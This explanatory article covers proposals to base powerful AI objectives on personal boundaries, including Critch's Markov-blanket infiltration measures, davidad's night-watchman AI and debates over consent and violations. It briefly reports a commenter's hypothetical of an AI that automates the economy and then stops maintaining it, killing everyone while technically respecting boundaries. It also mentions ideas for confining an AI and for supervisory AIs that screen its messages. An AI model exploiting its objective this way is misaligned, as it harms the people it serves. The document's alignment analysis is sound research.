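# Personal boundaries as the basis for respecting individuals in AI objectives

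## What it means to build an AI's objective around personal boundaries

A boundary-based objective is a goal, or part of a goal, that some researchers propose for very powerful artificial intelligence. An AI with this objective would leave each person in charge of a limited region, such as the body, the mind and perhaps the home, and would not steer what happens there toward outcomes of its own. The idea belongs to AI alignment, the field that studies what AI systems should aim at and how to make them aim at it. It took its present form in 2022, when the AI researcher Andrew Critch began publishing the essays in his *«Boundaries» Sequence*. The main alternative, which is older and more familiar, is to find out what people prefer and satisfy those preferences as much as possible.

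That rival approach already shapes how developers train AI systems. IEAI (2026), an ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, finds it in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they rated highly. A much harder case is an AI that acts on its own, can outthink everyone, and takes its goals from billions of people by the same rules for each. Thomas Cederborg's *A necessary Membrane formalism feature* (2024) examines such a system, called "group-derived AI" here. The best-known design is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought more clearly and had become more like the people they wish to be. Cederborg's *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025) treats several other proposals as variants of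 an AI that does what a group wants.

Every such design includes a preference adoption step, in which the AI decides whose preferences, about what and about whom, become its own goals. Cederborg's essays follow one person, Steve, through this step. The AI must not harm Steve, and it may give him only protections that everyone else also gets.

### When the highest total ruins one person

Suppose the whole population is Steve, Bob and Carol. The AI asks each of them to score three plans from 0 (ruin) to 10 (as good as life could be), then carries out the plan with the highest total. Steve owns some land that the other two could use.

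| Plan | Steve | Bob | Carol | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everyone alone | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Take half of Steve's land | 3 | 8 | 8 | 19 |
| Take his land and home, and confine him | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The AI confines Steve, although its rules aren't biased against him. It counts each person's scores the same, and if Bob had owned the land, Bob would have lost it. A larger population makes Steve's position worse. If eight billion people each gain one billionth of a point, the total gain is about eight points, more than the six that Steve loses.

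The totals also depend on how we choose the zero and the unit of each person's scale, and no fact about Steve can settle that choice. *«Boundaries», Part 1* (Critch, 2022) points out that the standard axioms of utility theory leave both open. If we double all of Steve's scores, the totals become 24, 22 and 20, and the AI leaves him alone.

The AI could instead judge each plan by the score of its worst-off person. The lowest scores in the table are 6, 3 and 0, so it would leave everyone in peace. Suppose Bob then decides that Steve is a heretic and finds it nearly unbearable that a heretic lives undisturbed. Bob's score for the first plan drops from 6 to 1, the lowest scores become 1, 3 and 0, and the AI takes half of Steve's land. Bob now has an external preference, which is a preference about how somebody else lives or fares and not about his own life. Adding up the scores and taking the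 lowest one both treat external preferences the same as preferences about one's own life.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes this objection more generally. Expected utility theory, the usual account of rational choice under uncertainty, does not specify which preferences are acceptable. The paper therefore argues for aligning an AI with standards suited to its social role, rather than with the preferences of a single user, a developer, or humanity as a whole.

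According to *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)* (2024), a serious proposal, the most recently published version of CEV, gives extra influence to anyone who values hurting other people for its own sake, and this flaw went unnoticed for many years. That influence is close to Bob's advantage. A comment under *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* quotes a note, now on a reference page about CEV, that accepts the finding and credits it to Cederborg.

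### What Critch means by a boundary

Critch starts from living things rather than from what they want. He defines a boundary as a layer that physically or cognitively separates a living system from its surroundings. His examples are a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, the firewall around a local computer network, a lasting separation between two social groups, and a national border. In 2023 he defined a boundary more briefly as "the approximate causal separation of regions" in physical space or in an abstract space such as cyberspace. That definition appears in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), where Chris Lakin gathered the scattered writing on boundaries and argued that the idea could supply a definition of safety.

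The boundary is defined by cause and effect. Traffic noise reaches Steve's thoughts through his ears, and Steve affects the traffic through his hands and voice; apart from such channels, the street and his thoughts have little effect on each other. The boundary encloses his interior, meaning his organs and thoughts, which Critch calls the "viscera". In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), Critch formalizes this idea using a Markov blanket, a set of variables which, once known, makes the inside and outside of a system statistically independent. The separation is only approximate, so he also measures how much it leaks. Infiltration is the information, in bits, that reaches a person's interior or actions from outside without passing through their perceptions. An electrode that directly altered Steve's decisions would cause a lot of infiltration, while telling him something would normally cause none.

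Critch's claim to novelty is narrow. Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments on the first essay that boundaries had long been central to Karl Friston's work on living systems and to the biological theory of self-producing systems. Critch agreed but said the insight had not properly reached economics and game theory.

In those fields, the gap appears in theories of bargaining, which usually assume a disagreement point (what each party gets if the talks fail) and treat it as fixed. Critch observes that in real life it can change. When a business negotiation fails, both sides ordinarily go home, but a person who makes an unacceptable threat may be arrested instead. To have a stable disagreement point, a party needs somewhere safe to go if the talks fail, and for many people that place is their home. If Bob may burn Steve's house down whenever Steve refuses to sell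 the land, then Steve's freedom to refuse is worth very little, even if the AI carefully records his refusal.

### Norms, preferences and boundaries

In everyday English, a boundary is often a rule that somebody sets for others, as in "you yelled at me and that crosses my boundaries". Critch's concept is different, and people confused the two often enough that *“Membranes” is better terminology than “boundaries” alone* (2023) proposed changing the word. A commenter under that post explained that declaring a boundary cannot be enough to create one in the technical sense, because someone could then draw theirs around another person and shoot anyone who came to talk to that person.

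Norms are connected to boundaries. Critch imagines a man named Alex who wants to hug his boss in a culture where people ask before touching. The boss's skin and the space around it form a physical boundary between them, and the norm tells Alex to ask permission before crossing it. In another culture Alex might hug without asking, but the boss's skin would still be a boundary. Replying to the proposal to change the word, Critch suggested that many norms of this kind tell people whether they may cross a given boundary, and by what procedure.

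His examples vary more than this suggests, though. A cell membrane exists whether or not anyone recognises it. A fence does too, but law and custom make the yard behind it the family's, and two countries may draw that line differently. A commenter under *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024) raised the same worry about property rights and the sovereignty of towns. This matters for anyone writing an objective, because an AI could perhaps find the boundaries of a body by studying the world, but people have to agree on the boundaries that lie further out.

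The more ambitious part of the proposal is to treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences. For this reason, Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3b*, avoids writing that humans *prefer* to have some boundary respected. He argues that an outsider can often detect a boundary by measuring how much information the variables on its two sides share, and that a second outsider with the same data should get about the same answer. Preferences are subjective, and outsiders have to infer them from behaviour. In *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, Lakin gives the example of a bacterium, which one can respect by leaving its membrane intact, without any theory of what it wants.

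Critch applies the same idea to confining an AI to a computer from which it should not reach the outside world. He would define the confinement by information flow, which others can check. Some people have suggested instead that a well-aligned AI would stay inside simply because humans prefer it to.

This is a decent reason to think that observers could agree on where Steve's boundary runs, but a much weaker reason to think they could agree on which crossings are bad without mentioning preferences. A commenter on Lakin's post raised the example of viruses. A virus generally enters a cell through the cell's own machinery, much as nutrients do, and the commenter could not say what separates the two cases without referring to what the cell would prefer. Critch is not entirely consistent on the matter either. In the essay with the mathematics, he describes the preservation of boundaries as a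 kind of preference that is special because outsiders can verify what it means.

For Critch, a boundary crossing is a violation when the person's own decision-making did not admit it. In his example, the outside world, including an electrician, by default affects a home mainly through its owner's decisions. An owner who asks for a repair opens the boundary for that purpose only. The electrician may fix the thermostat but may not sneak in to unplug the living-room heater, even if that would prevent electrical trouble later, and certainly may not rig the thermostat to send emails from the owner's account. Critch wants AI systems to help people in this limited way. He also allows small departures from the job. If the electrician overhears a phone call about a television series and chips in with a joke, the right response is to laugh.

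### A minimum for everyone, or full respect for each

Proponents of boundaries differ in how much they want the idea to achieve. The modest aim is to avoid catastrophe. Its main advocate is David Dalrymple (davidad), who made boundaries part of the safety specification in his Open Agency Architecture, a plan for getting useful work out of powerful AI under mathematically stated constraints. Lakin (2023) explains the reasoning in *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality*, an account davidad endorsed. Ideally the first very capable AI would implement something like CEV, but that looks extremely hard. The first systems should therefore have only the smallest part of morality that keeps people safe, and the rest of alignment can wait until the immediate danger has passed.

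Davidad envisions the result as a "night watchman", an AI that does "no more and no less than ensuring a baseline level of security". Its score is again that of the worst-off citizen, but each citizen's score depends only on how far others violate their boundary and how far they fall short of a baseline of natural resources. Bob's misery at seeing Steve left in peace doesn't count, because it does not violate Bob's boundary.

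The restriction has drawbacks, and davidad accepts some of them. He thinks an AI of this sort could protect people from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, which develops inside the patient's own boundary. He also agrees that designers would have to specify clean air, clean water and a few other things separately. A commenter on Lakin's compilation described a worse problem, in which an AI automates the entire economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stops maintaining the machines. Everybody dies, yet in the commenter's view the AI has respected every boundary. Lakin replied that an AI that had promised its support would be stealing from people by withdrawing it, but this answers the objection only if the AI made such a promise.

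Interest in the modest aim has continued. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Eric Neyman (2025) arrived at a similar proposal for artificial superintelligence and learned only afterwards that davidad and the engineer Eric Drexler had been considering one in 2022.

The ambitious aim is to respect each individual fully, so that Steve would have no good reason to wish the AI had never existed. Cederborg shows that a boundary around Steve will not reliably protect him from a clever AI that already wants to hurt him, so his protection must also cover which preferences the AI adopts. Even that would not give Steve everything he cares about, and Cederborg gives an example of what it leaves out that involves no malice.

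A historical monument that several people care about belongs to the shared state, which is everything that lies in no single person's protected zone. A person's protected zone is the part of the world over which the AI's objective gives them the final say. Suppose it matters enormously to Steve that any AI leave the monument untouched as a ruin, while Carol wants it to have a roof. Any rule that puts the monument in Steve's zone also puts it in Carol's, and the AI cannot give both of them the final say over whether it gets a roof.

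Perhaps the AI could limit itself there to Pareto improvements, changes that make someone better off by their own standards and nobody worse off by theirs. Davidad has proposed a restriction of this kind for negotiations over what an AI may do, with a world without the AI as the baseline. This restriction would have protected Steve in the table above, since both plans for his land leave him below the 6 he has when left alone. At the monument it leads to a standstill, because a roof makes Steve worse off and leaving the ruin as it is does nothing for Carol. Three people might still find another project that suits them all, but Cederborg argues that among billions of people no action would ever qualify.

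## Locating a person's boundary in a model of the world

Before an AI can leave Steve in charge of anything, it must work out which part of the world is Steve. Its model of the world may at first contain no people, only quantities such as temperature and voltage at many places and times, with Steve's body and thoughts somewhere among them. To find him, Davidad's proposal relies on the mathematics in Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, which sets out what an AI would have to look for.

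### Splitting the world into four parts

Critch divides time into steps and describes the whole world at each step with a single state, W. The state at one step determines how likely each possible state is at the next. He then splits W into four parts.

| Symbol | Part | In Steve's case |
|---|---|---|
| V | Interior | His organs and thoughts |
| A | Active boundary: features that the interior mainly controls, or "actions" | His grip and his voice |
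| P | Passive boundary: features that the environment mainly controls, or "perceptions" | The light on his retinas, the sound at his eardrums |
| E | Environment | Bob, Carol, the street and everything else |

Anyone who knew all four parts could reconstruct W, and no part repeats what another contains. The parts don't have to be separate regions of space.

If the boundary were perfect, influence would travel only in a loop, from the street to Steve's senses, then to his thoughts, his muscles and back to the street. The street would not directly affect his thoughts or muscles, and his thoughts would not directly affect the street or his senses. Critch measures leaks along these direct routes with conditional mutual information, written I(X; Y | Z), which is the number of bits of information you gain about X by learning Y when you already know Z.

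Infiltration = Agg over t of I( Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ )

Exfiltration = Agg over t of I( Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁ ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ )

Suppose you already know Steve's thoughts, actions and perceptions at step t. Infiltration is how much better you could predict his thoughts and actions at the next step if you also learned the state of his surroundings. Exfiltration is how much better you could predict his perceptions and surroundings at the next step if you already knew his surroundings, perceptions and actions and also learned his thoughts. A scanner that displayed thoughts he had never voiced would produce some exfiltration.

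"Agg" stands for any way of combining the steps into one number, and Critch suggests an average, a discounted average or the maximum. If somebody passes one bit straight into Steve's brain at one step in a thousand, the average is 0.001 bits and the maximum is 1. An AI whose objective only required a low average could therefore interfere heavily, provided it did so rarely.

Influence through the senses doesn't count as infiltration, so a broadcast could change everything Steve believes without raising his measured infiltration. A low figure therefore means that nobody is bypassing his senses, but somebody could still be manipulating him through them.

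### A coin that flips a switch in Steve's body

A small example shows what the number measures. Let V be a switch inside one of Steve's cells that is either off or on. Let E be a fair coin, with sides marked "off" and "on", that somebody tosses at every step. Steve does not perceive the coin. At each step, the switch copies the coin with probability q and otherwise stays as it was.

Suppose the switch is off. If the coin lands on "off", the switch stays off whether it copies or not. If the coin lands on "on", the switch changes with probability q. An observer who can't see the coin therefore expects a change with probability q/2. An observer who can see it is certain of no change half the time, and expects a change with probability q the other half. The case where the switch starts on is symmetrical. Infiltration is the uncertainty that seeing the coin removes:

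Infiltration = H(q/2) − ½ H(q)

Here H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether something with probability x will happen.

| q | H(q/2) | ½ H(q) | Infiltration in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.286 | 0.234 | 0.052 |
| 0.5 | 0.811 | 0.500 | 0.311 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose that in one case turning the switch on makes the cell attack a tumour, and in another it makes the cell release a poison that kills Steve. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so at q = 0.1 the infiltration is 0.052 bits in both. Mutual information depends only on how likely the values are, not on how they affect Steve.

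The number of bits doesn't measure how severe the harm is either. One coin toss that decides whether Steve lives or dies can carry at most one bit, while eight tosses that each change something trivial in his body can carry eight.

If the coin has "on" on both sides, infiltration is zero because nobody learns anything by looking at the coin, even though the switch still ends up on. A designer would have to measure infiltration across the range of things the AI might do. Otherwise, an AI that was certain to poison Steve would be measured as causing no infiltration.

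### Decisions that keep the decision-maker going

A sealed flask also has little exchange with its surroundings, so low leakage isn't enough to identify a living thing. Critch also requires the boundary and interior to make decisions together. He represents this with a decision rule, r, which takes V, A and P, but not E, at one step and gives probabilities for V and A at the next.

In reality, the next state of Steve's interior also depends a little on E, so the rule is usually slightly wrong. Critch calls this gap the description error. It can be measured by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which captures how surprised someone would be by what happens if they predicted it with the rule. If the description error is zero, infiltration must be zero too. A small error doesn't mean that Steve decides well, because a rule that predicts all his bad habits also fits him perfectly.

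The last requirement is that decisions made according to the rule keep it true. Steve eats and stays out of traffic, so the same rule still describes him next year and the four-way split still holds. Critch admits that this is somewhat circular, since the system has to preserve its own tendency to preserve itself. A matching rule describes the surroundings, and Steve survives only if both rules continue to hold. This is how Critch represents an organism's need for a niche.

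Friston, whose work on living systems overlaps with Critch's, assumes that organisms minimise free energy, which is roughly their surprise at what they sense. Critch thinks this is a mistake. He argues that many organisms settle for what is good enough, and that they persist because they keep working as decision-makers. He also objects that minimising free energy does not allow for bargains in which organisms save energy and use it for their own goals.

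It is less clear that Critch's definition excludes a rock, because he doesn't specify what kind of rule r can be. The rule "stay as you are" describes a rock very accurately and keeps it a rock.

### When the person moves

Abram Demski argues in *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets* (2023) that a person's movement alone defeats the Markov blanket approach, an argument he credits to Sam Eisenstat. Suppose the AI's model is a network of nodes, each recording what is in one small region of space at one moment. A Markov blanket is then a set of nodes that separates one part of the network from the rest. Steve is standing on a corner and will turn left if he smells bread and right if he doesn't, so a minute later he will be in one of two places. A blanket that covers both places also encloses a lot of empty air, while one that covers neither leaves Steve out.

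Waiting to see which way Steve goes doesn't help the AI. Whether a set of nodes is a Markov blanket depends on the probabilities before anyone learns the nodes' values, and once the AI knows the complete state of the world, any set passes the test trivially. The AI could start from a model with a node that represents Steve wherever he is, but then it has already found him and doesn't need the blanket.

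John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that this notion of a blanket is too narrow, because any variable will do if it makes the inside and outside independent. The temperature of Steve's skin qualifies, even though the AI has to look in different places to find it. Demski accepted the point and added a note that the argument had unnecessarily assumed that a blanket must relate neatly to a causal model. Another commenter observed that Critch's boundary is a function of the state of the world, so it can pick out the left-hand pavement in one state and the right-hand pavement in another.

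Demski's remaining worry was that a variable calculated from all over the world may not come with directions of influence. Critch needs to know which influences run inward and which run outward, and a causal network supplies those directions. Wentworth agreed that the simplest version of the idea is missing something about where the agent is.

With this reply, the definition still holds, but the search is about as hard as before, because writing down "the temperature of Steve's skin" as a function of the physical state of the world requires already being able to find Steve. An AI that can't do this has to search an enormous range of functions.

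### Whether the boundary is in Steve or in the model

Even a successful search might reveal more about the AI's model than about Steve. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues make this criticism of Friston and his followers in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*. Judea Pearl, who introduced Markov blankets, used them as a tool for reasoning about networks of variables. In such a network, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. Friston's followers often write as though the blanket were a physical thing, like a cell membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the mathematics doesn't justify this, and that the conclusion depends mostly on the extra assumptions needed to reach it.

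One such assumption is which variables count as inside the boundary. Every variable in a network has its own Markov blanket, so finding a blanket doesn't identify which variables make up the organism. Friston's well-known demonstration simulates a soup of particles that settles into something like a cell. To find its "membrane", he first had to designate the eight most densely connected elements as the interior. He also counted only the electrochemical influences between particles and ignored the Newtonian forces also in the simulation.

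The knee-jerk reflex shows how this can fail. A tap from a doctor's hammer or a command from the patient's brain can make the patient's spinal neurons fire. If we take the brain's command as the interior, its Markov blanket includes the neurons it affects and the other cause of their firing, so the doctor's hammer becomes part of the patient's boundary. If we move the neurons into the interior, the hammer becomes an ordinary input, but the blanket now includes anything else that could move the leg, such as a stranger kicking it.

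Critch avoids this problem because he sorts variables by which side controls them, so the hammer would stay in E. But his classification still depends on how detailed the model is. In a coarse model, the hammer acts directly on the spinal neurons, which counts as infiltration. In a finer model, the hammer strikes a tendon, and the stretch sends a signal to the spine. If we count the tendon as part of P, the same tap causes no infiltration.

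The length of a time step matters in a similar way, although Critch suspects that it isn't crucial. Physical influences take time to travel, so if the steps are short enough, a bullet spends at least one of them in Steve's skin before going deeper. If P includes everything that happens in the skin, then knowing P already tells us about the bullet, and infiltration stays at zero while Steve dies. We could still detect the killing from the decision rule, since no rule for Steve's choices fits a corpse. For infiltration to register the bullet, the designer has to restrict P to what Steve's senses pick up and put the rest of his skin in the interior. The designer also has to fix this division in advance, or an AI could count the tip of its electrode as one of his senses.

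Scott Garrabrant, whose earlier model of agents resembles Critch's, praised the essay but doubted the split between A and P. He expects that both sides, or neither, control some parts of a boundary, and he would let A and P overlap. Steve's hand, for example, pushes a door and feels it at the same moment. Critch replied that one could divide the boundary into very fine features and assign each to the side that controls it more, using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. Garrabrant found this a little too approximate. The disagreement affects how much infiltration is measured, because information from outside counts as infiltration if it reaches A but not if it reaches P. If Bob pushes Steve's hand aside, whether that counts may depend on how the designer classified the hand.

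Garrabrant also questions Critch's assumption of a single clock for the whole world. He thinks that time, like a boundary, is mostly a matter of some things screening off others. Davidad agrees in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* that the single clock is "clearly inadequate". He would rather record only which events causally precede which others, and thinks this may be enough for his purposes. He considers Garrabrant's fuller account better still, but expects boundaries to be even harder to define in it.

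### Algorithms that look for boundaries and agents

Some researchers have tried to automate the search for boundaries. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, work in Friston's tradition but accept much of what its critics say. They write that a blanket shows only that a system can be divided at that point, and that a system has exponentially many possible blankets. They prefer the division that gives the simplest account of how the whole system behaves.

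Their algorithm tracks many small elements over time and labels each one, at each moment, as object, boundary or environment. The labels can change, so a boundary can move, which Eisenstat's fixed nodes didn't allow. However, an element has to be part of the boundary before it can change from environment to object.

Beck and Ramstead ran the algorithm on four simulations. In Newton's cradle, the desk toy with five hanging balls, an older method with fixed labels always found a single object centred on the middle ball. The new algorithm usually labelled the moving balls as the object and the still ones as the environment, with a boundary that appeared only briefly during collisions. In the next most common result, the still balls were the boundary, with the object on one side and the environment on the other. Both results match ways people see the toy, but they identify different parts of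 it as the object.

On a burning fuse, the algorithm usually identified the flame as an object that moves along and sometimes goes out. In some runs it identified the burnt part of the fuse instead, though the flame scored much higher. Beck and Ramstead also tested the algorithm on the Lorenz attractor, a standard example of chaos in which a point circles between two regions. It labeled the point "object" in one region and "environment" in the other.

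The simulated cell is closest to Steve's case. Particles gathered into a nucleus surrounded by a membrane, which later grew rotating arms. Beck and Ramstead allowed for eleven objects and the algorithm found five, including a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. This was a success for them because they had hoped it would separate the parts of the cell, but it would be a poor result for an AI that needed to protect the cell. The algorithm labeled the membrane as a different object when it grew arms, and kept switching the labels of eight particles between the nucleus and the membrane. Steve changes much more than this between childhood and old age. Beck and Ramstead also caution that their linear approximations make the algorithm unreliable for prediction.

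Their test for whether two objects are of the same type raises a further problem, because it treats objects as equivalent if their boundaries behave the same way, whatever happens inside. An AI that judged only by this test would see no difference if somebody replaced Steve's interior with a mechanism that moved and spoke exactly as he does.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) identifies agents by their decisions instead of their surfaces. It defines an agent, roughly, as something that would choose differently if its choices had different effects. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider, so this test excludes the rock, which Critch's definition seems to include.

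The simplest example is a mouse on a row of three icy squares. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, the mouse changes its choice. The algorithm detects such responses by varying one thing, holding everything else in the model fixed, and checking whether another thing changes. It can also distinguish what the mouse wants from what is useful for getting it. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to how slippery the ice is, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means of getting the cheese.

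Kenton and colleagues prove that their method recovers the correct diagram, assuming that agents always choose what is best for them and can respond to every change, and that the experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way. Such experiments are feasible on a simulated mouse, and the paper suggests software simulations as a natural place to use the method. Applying it to Steve would mean repeatedly rearranging his life to see how he reacts, which is much of what his boundary is supposed to prevent.

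The definition also classifies some things oddly. A thermostat isn't an agent, because it would behave the same way if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because they would have built it differently for a heater that cooled the room. A person in a coma wouldn't count as an agent during the coma, though nobody would conclude that an AI could do as it liked with their body. An algorithm for finding agents could help an AI notice Steve, but whether he has a boundary shouldn't depend on the algorithm's result.

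### Choosing between the cell, the person and the nation

The number of agents in a system can also depend on how detailed the model of it is. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a common design for learning systems, in which an "actor" chooses actions using a "critic's" estimates of how much reward each would bring. A detailed diagram of this design has two agents with different goals, while a coarser one that omits some of the variables has a single agent that pursues the reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both diagrams accurate.

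The same difficulty arises on a larger scale with Steve. His cells have membranes, his family has a house, and his country has a border, and Critch's formulas apply to all of them. Whether families and nations should have their own protection is partly a cultural question. Protecting boundaries at one scale can also conflict with protecting them at another. A surgeon who removes a tumour with Steve's permission destroys many cells, each with its own boundary.

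Davidad thinks people should choose the boundaries. He mainly means those around beings that matter morally, above all humans, and to some degree animals, plants and institutions. His main plan is for people to help build the AI's catalogue of what exists in the world. The AI could then identify, in a separate layer of interpretation, which entries have boundaries. He has also considered building the concept of a boundary into the AI's basic way of modelling things, so that it would be more likely to model people at all. This might help, but it wouldn't settle the choice of scale, since he would use the same concept for cells of moving fluid.

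The AI's own abilities could undermine the choice of boundary. Lakin remarked to davidad that other agents are sovereign to an observer only to the extent that the observer lacks information about what is inside them. This abstraction fails for an observer with a detailed enough brain scan and the means to simulate it. An AI that could predict a person neuron by neuron might have no use for the concept of that person. Davidad suggested, while saying he hadn't thought much about it, that an AI could use boundaries to identify the humans and then treat them as players in a cooperative game, even if its own model more naturally treated them as part of the environment.

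Pregnancy is harder, because one living thing is inside another. Suppose the fetus is V and the umbilical cord belongs to P. Nearly everything from the mother then reaches the fetus through P, so infiltration is low. If P includes only what the fetus senses, the mother's hormones and anything she drinks reach the fetus without passing through P, so infiltration is high. We could also treat the fetus as part of the mother's interior, with no separate boundary. The formulas give a number for each of these divisions but no reason to prefer one.

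Critch's requirement that a living thing's own decisions keep it going doesn't give a date either, because that ability develops gradually. A commenter on *«Boundaries», Part 3a* asked whether a child has full boundaries at ten, fifteen or twenty, and how to describe somebody who loses their agency over years of dying. Another commenter, on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, listed the fetus as a case that people's preferences may have to decide. That commenter also asked how much of a toxin one person may give another before it violates a boundary, and whether exhaled carbon dioxide is acceptable. People who share a room slightly alter one another's blood chemistry by breathing, so a limit of zero would keep everyone apart. The limit has to be above zero, and because bits don't measure harm, the designer needs another standard to set it.

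## Deciding which crossings are violations and what the AI must do about them

People alter one another's bodies just by breathing, so an AI that protects Steve needs a way to tell a harmless crossing from a violation. Critch has suggested checking whether Steve's own decision-making let the influence in, while davidad suggests checking whether the influence makes Steve behave in ways that a model of him with an intact boundary fails to predict.

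### Two tests for a violation

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch gives the example of two paramecia, single-celled pond creatures, named Alex and Bailey. Alex's decision rule leads it to open its membrane to swap DNA. If Alex does this in a way that lets Bailey's decision rule keep operating, and that rule leads Bailey to open its membrane too, then DNA crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it. For humans, Critch points to the Belmont Report, the American statement of ethical principles for research on human subjects, which requires scientists to respect people's ability to decide for themselves. He regards science as a kind of superhuman intelligence and thinks the report is one of the clearest accounts of how such an intelligence should treat people.

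Davidad explained his test, which compares two models of Steve, in the comments on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*. In the boundary model, the outside world affects Steve only through his senses. The other is the best model that has the same parts but allows any influence to cross the boundary directly. An action pierces Steve's boundary if the boundary model predicts worse, relative to the other model, than it would have without the action.

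Suppose Steve's arm twitches in one minute out of a hundred while he is resting, and the boundary model includes this. Bob implants a device that jerks the arm whenever he presses a button, which he does in half of all minutes. We can measure prediction error as surprise, −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the model gave to what happened. The boundary model gave the jerk a probability of 0.01, so its surprise is 6.64 bits, while the surprise of a model that includes the button is 0. In the other minutes, the two models have the same surprise. The gap in surprise between them was 0 before the implant and now averages 3.32 bits a minute.

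If Bob presses the button every minute, the gap rises to 6.64 bits. Critch's infiltration would then be zero, as it was for the coin with "on" on both sides. Davidad's test does better here, provided the designer keeps the boundary model fixed, because a model refitted to Steve's life with the device would predict the jerks.

The comparison with what would have happened anyway has an unpleasant consequence. Davidad thinks enclosing Steve's house in concrete would probably pierce his boundary, because we expect a person to be able to walk to the next street. But if Steve is already a prisoner, adding more concrete causes no further error, so the AI would be allowed to reinforce his prison.

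Here is how the tests seem to apply to six cases. Neither Critch nor davidad has gone through this list, so most entries are inferences from their definitions.

| Case | Did the organism's own decision-making admit it? | Does it break the model of an intact boundary? |
|---|---|---|
| A surgeon removes Steve's tumour with his consent | Yes | Yes, unless the model allows for consent |
| A virus enters through a cell's own machinery | Yes, but the cell's rule soon stops working | Yes, unless the model of a normal cell includes infection |
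| A cell takes in nutrients | Yes | No |
| Steve breathes in carbon dioxide that Carol exhaled | Only in the sense that he keeps breathing | No, at ordinary levels |
| Bob sounds an air horn in Steve's ear | Not in the everyday sense | Yes, if it damages his hearing |
| A persuasive message changes Steve's mind | Yes | No, if it resembles ordinary persuasion |

Critch's definition offers a way to separate the virus from the nutrients without considering the cell's preferences, because it also requires an organism's decisions to keep its decision rule an accurate description of how it behaves. The rule still describes a cell that has taken in nutrients, but it no longer describes an infected cell, which starts making viruses.

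In a comment on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Evan Miyazono asked whether euthanasia must always be a violation if boundaries depend on the continuation of life. Suppose Steve is dying and asks for it. His own decision-making allows the crossing, but the crossing permanently ends his decision-making. A designer who uses Critch's survival requirement to condemn the virus needs some other reason to respect Steve's request.

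Davidad's test sets a limit on carbon dioxide, which a count of bits could not do. He calls the range of influences that the boundary model covers its "operating conditions". That range includes Carol's breath in a shared office but not a sealed room where the gas builds up until people faint. However, the range describes what is usual, and many usual things are bad for people. Miyazono asked about a little ethanol and then about a lot of it, and a good model of ordinary people would predict drunkenness rather well. Davidad says that giving somebody free food is probably fine, provided the person has the usual amount of control over whether to accept it. This proviso would stop Bob from spiking Steve's drink, and it brings davidad's test close to Critch's.

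Davidad sees no fundamental difference between sound and touch. Ordinary speech is acceptable because the boundary model includes hearing. An air horn is unacceptable if it deafens Steve, since deafness is a change in his interior that we can't sensibly call a change of mind. Lakin is less sympathetic to complaints about noise. He thinks people who find others distracting should usually become less distractible, because anyone who lets others declare their own boundaries is easy to exploit. He makes an exception for the air horn, where society agrees to blame the person holding it.

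The horn is a difficult case for Critch's definition, which allows a decision rule to be any function of Steve's interior, actions and perceptions. Steve perceives the noise, so a rule that accurately describes him going deaf fits the definition as well as one that describes him choosing lunch. To object to the horn, we have to use "decision" in its everyday sense, which the formula doesn't define.

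Persuasion exposes the same gap, and davidad calls it a weak point of the whole concept. A stimulus unlike anything people have met before would pierce the boundary, but familiar kinds of advertising would not, even though he considers some of them "already pretty bad". Offering Steve a bad trade that he is sure to accept because of an advert he has just seen would not be a violation either. Davidad suggests two extra protections. One would forbid autonomous superhuman systems to communicate with people at all. Isolated, less capable supervisory AIs would reject any action that they could interpret as a meaningful message. The other would adopt a formal criterion for deception, but this requires treating Steve's mental states as beliefs about the world, which davidad doubts is entirely accurate. A commenter replied that the ban was probably out of the question because countries and companies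 already use such systems against one another. The ban would also rule out an AI doctor that explains a diagnosis.

Another commenter predicted that every such definition would be either too narrow or too wide. A narrow definition would leave easy ways to destroy somebody without piercing their boundary. Davidad's answers support this, since he says that destroying all of a person's food sources would almost surely not pierce their boundary. Lakin suggested that a boundary extending to property would cover the case, but the questioner pointed out that the food belongs to a farmer. Under a wide definition, people would cross one another's boundaries all day long, and "implied consent" would have to determine which crossings were acceptable. Someone fairly replied that nobody had proved this prediction. Its claim about wide definitions also goes too far, because even if consent decides which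 crossings are acceptable, the AI still needs to know where it has to ask, and whom.

### Consent and the scope of a task

If davidad's test were the only rule, surgery would be a violation. A scalpel opens Steve's skin and an anaesthetic stops him from responding to anything, so the model of an intact Steve fails completely. Davidad uses this case to explain why an AI needs "boundary protocols", procedures by which people can open their boundaries to one another. Without them, a patient who wanted the operation could not stop an overzealous AI from preventing it.

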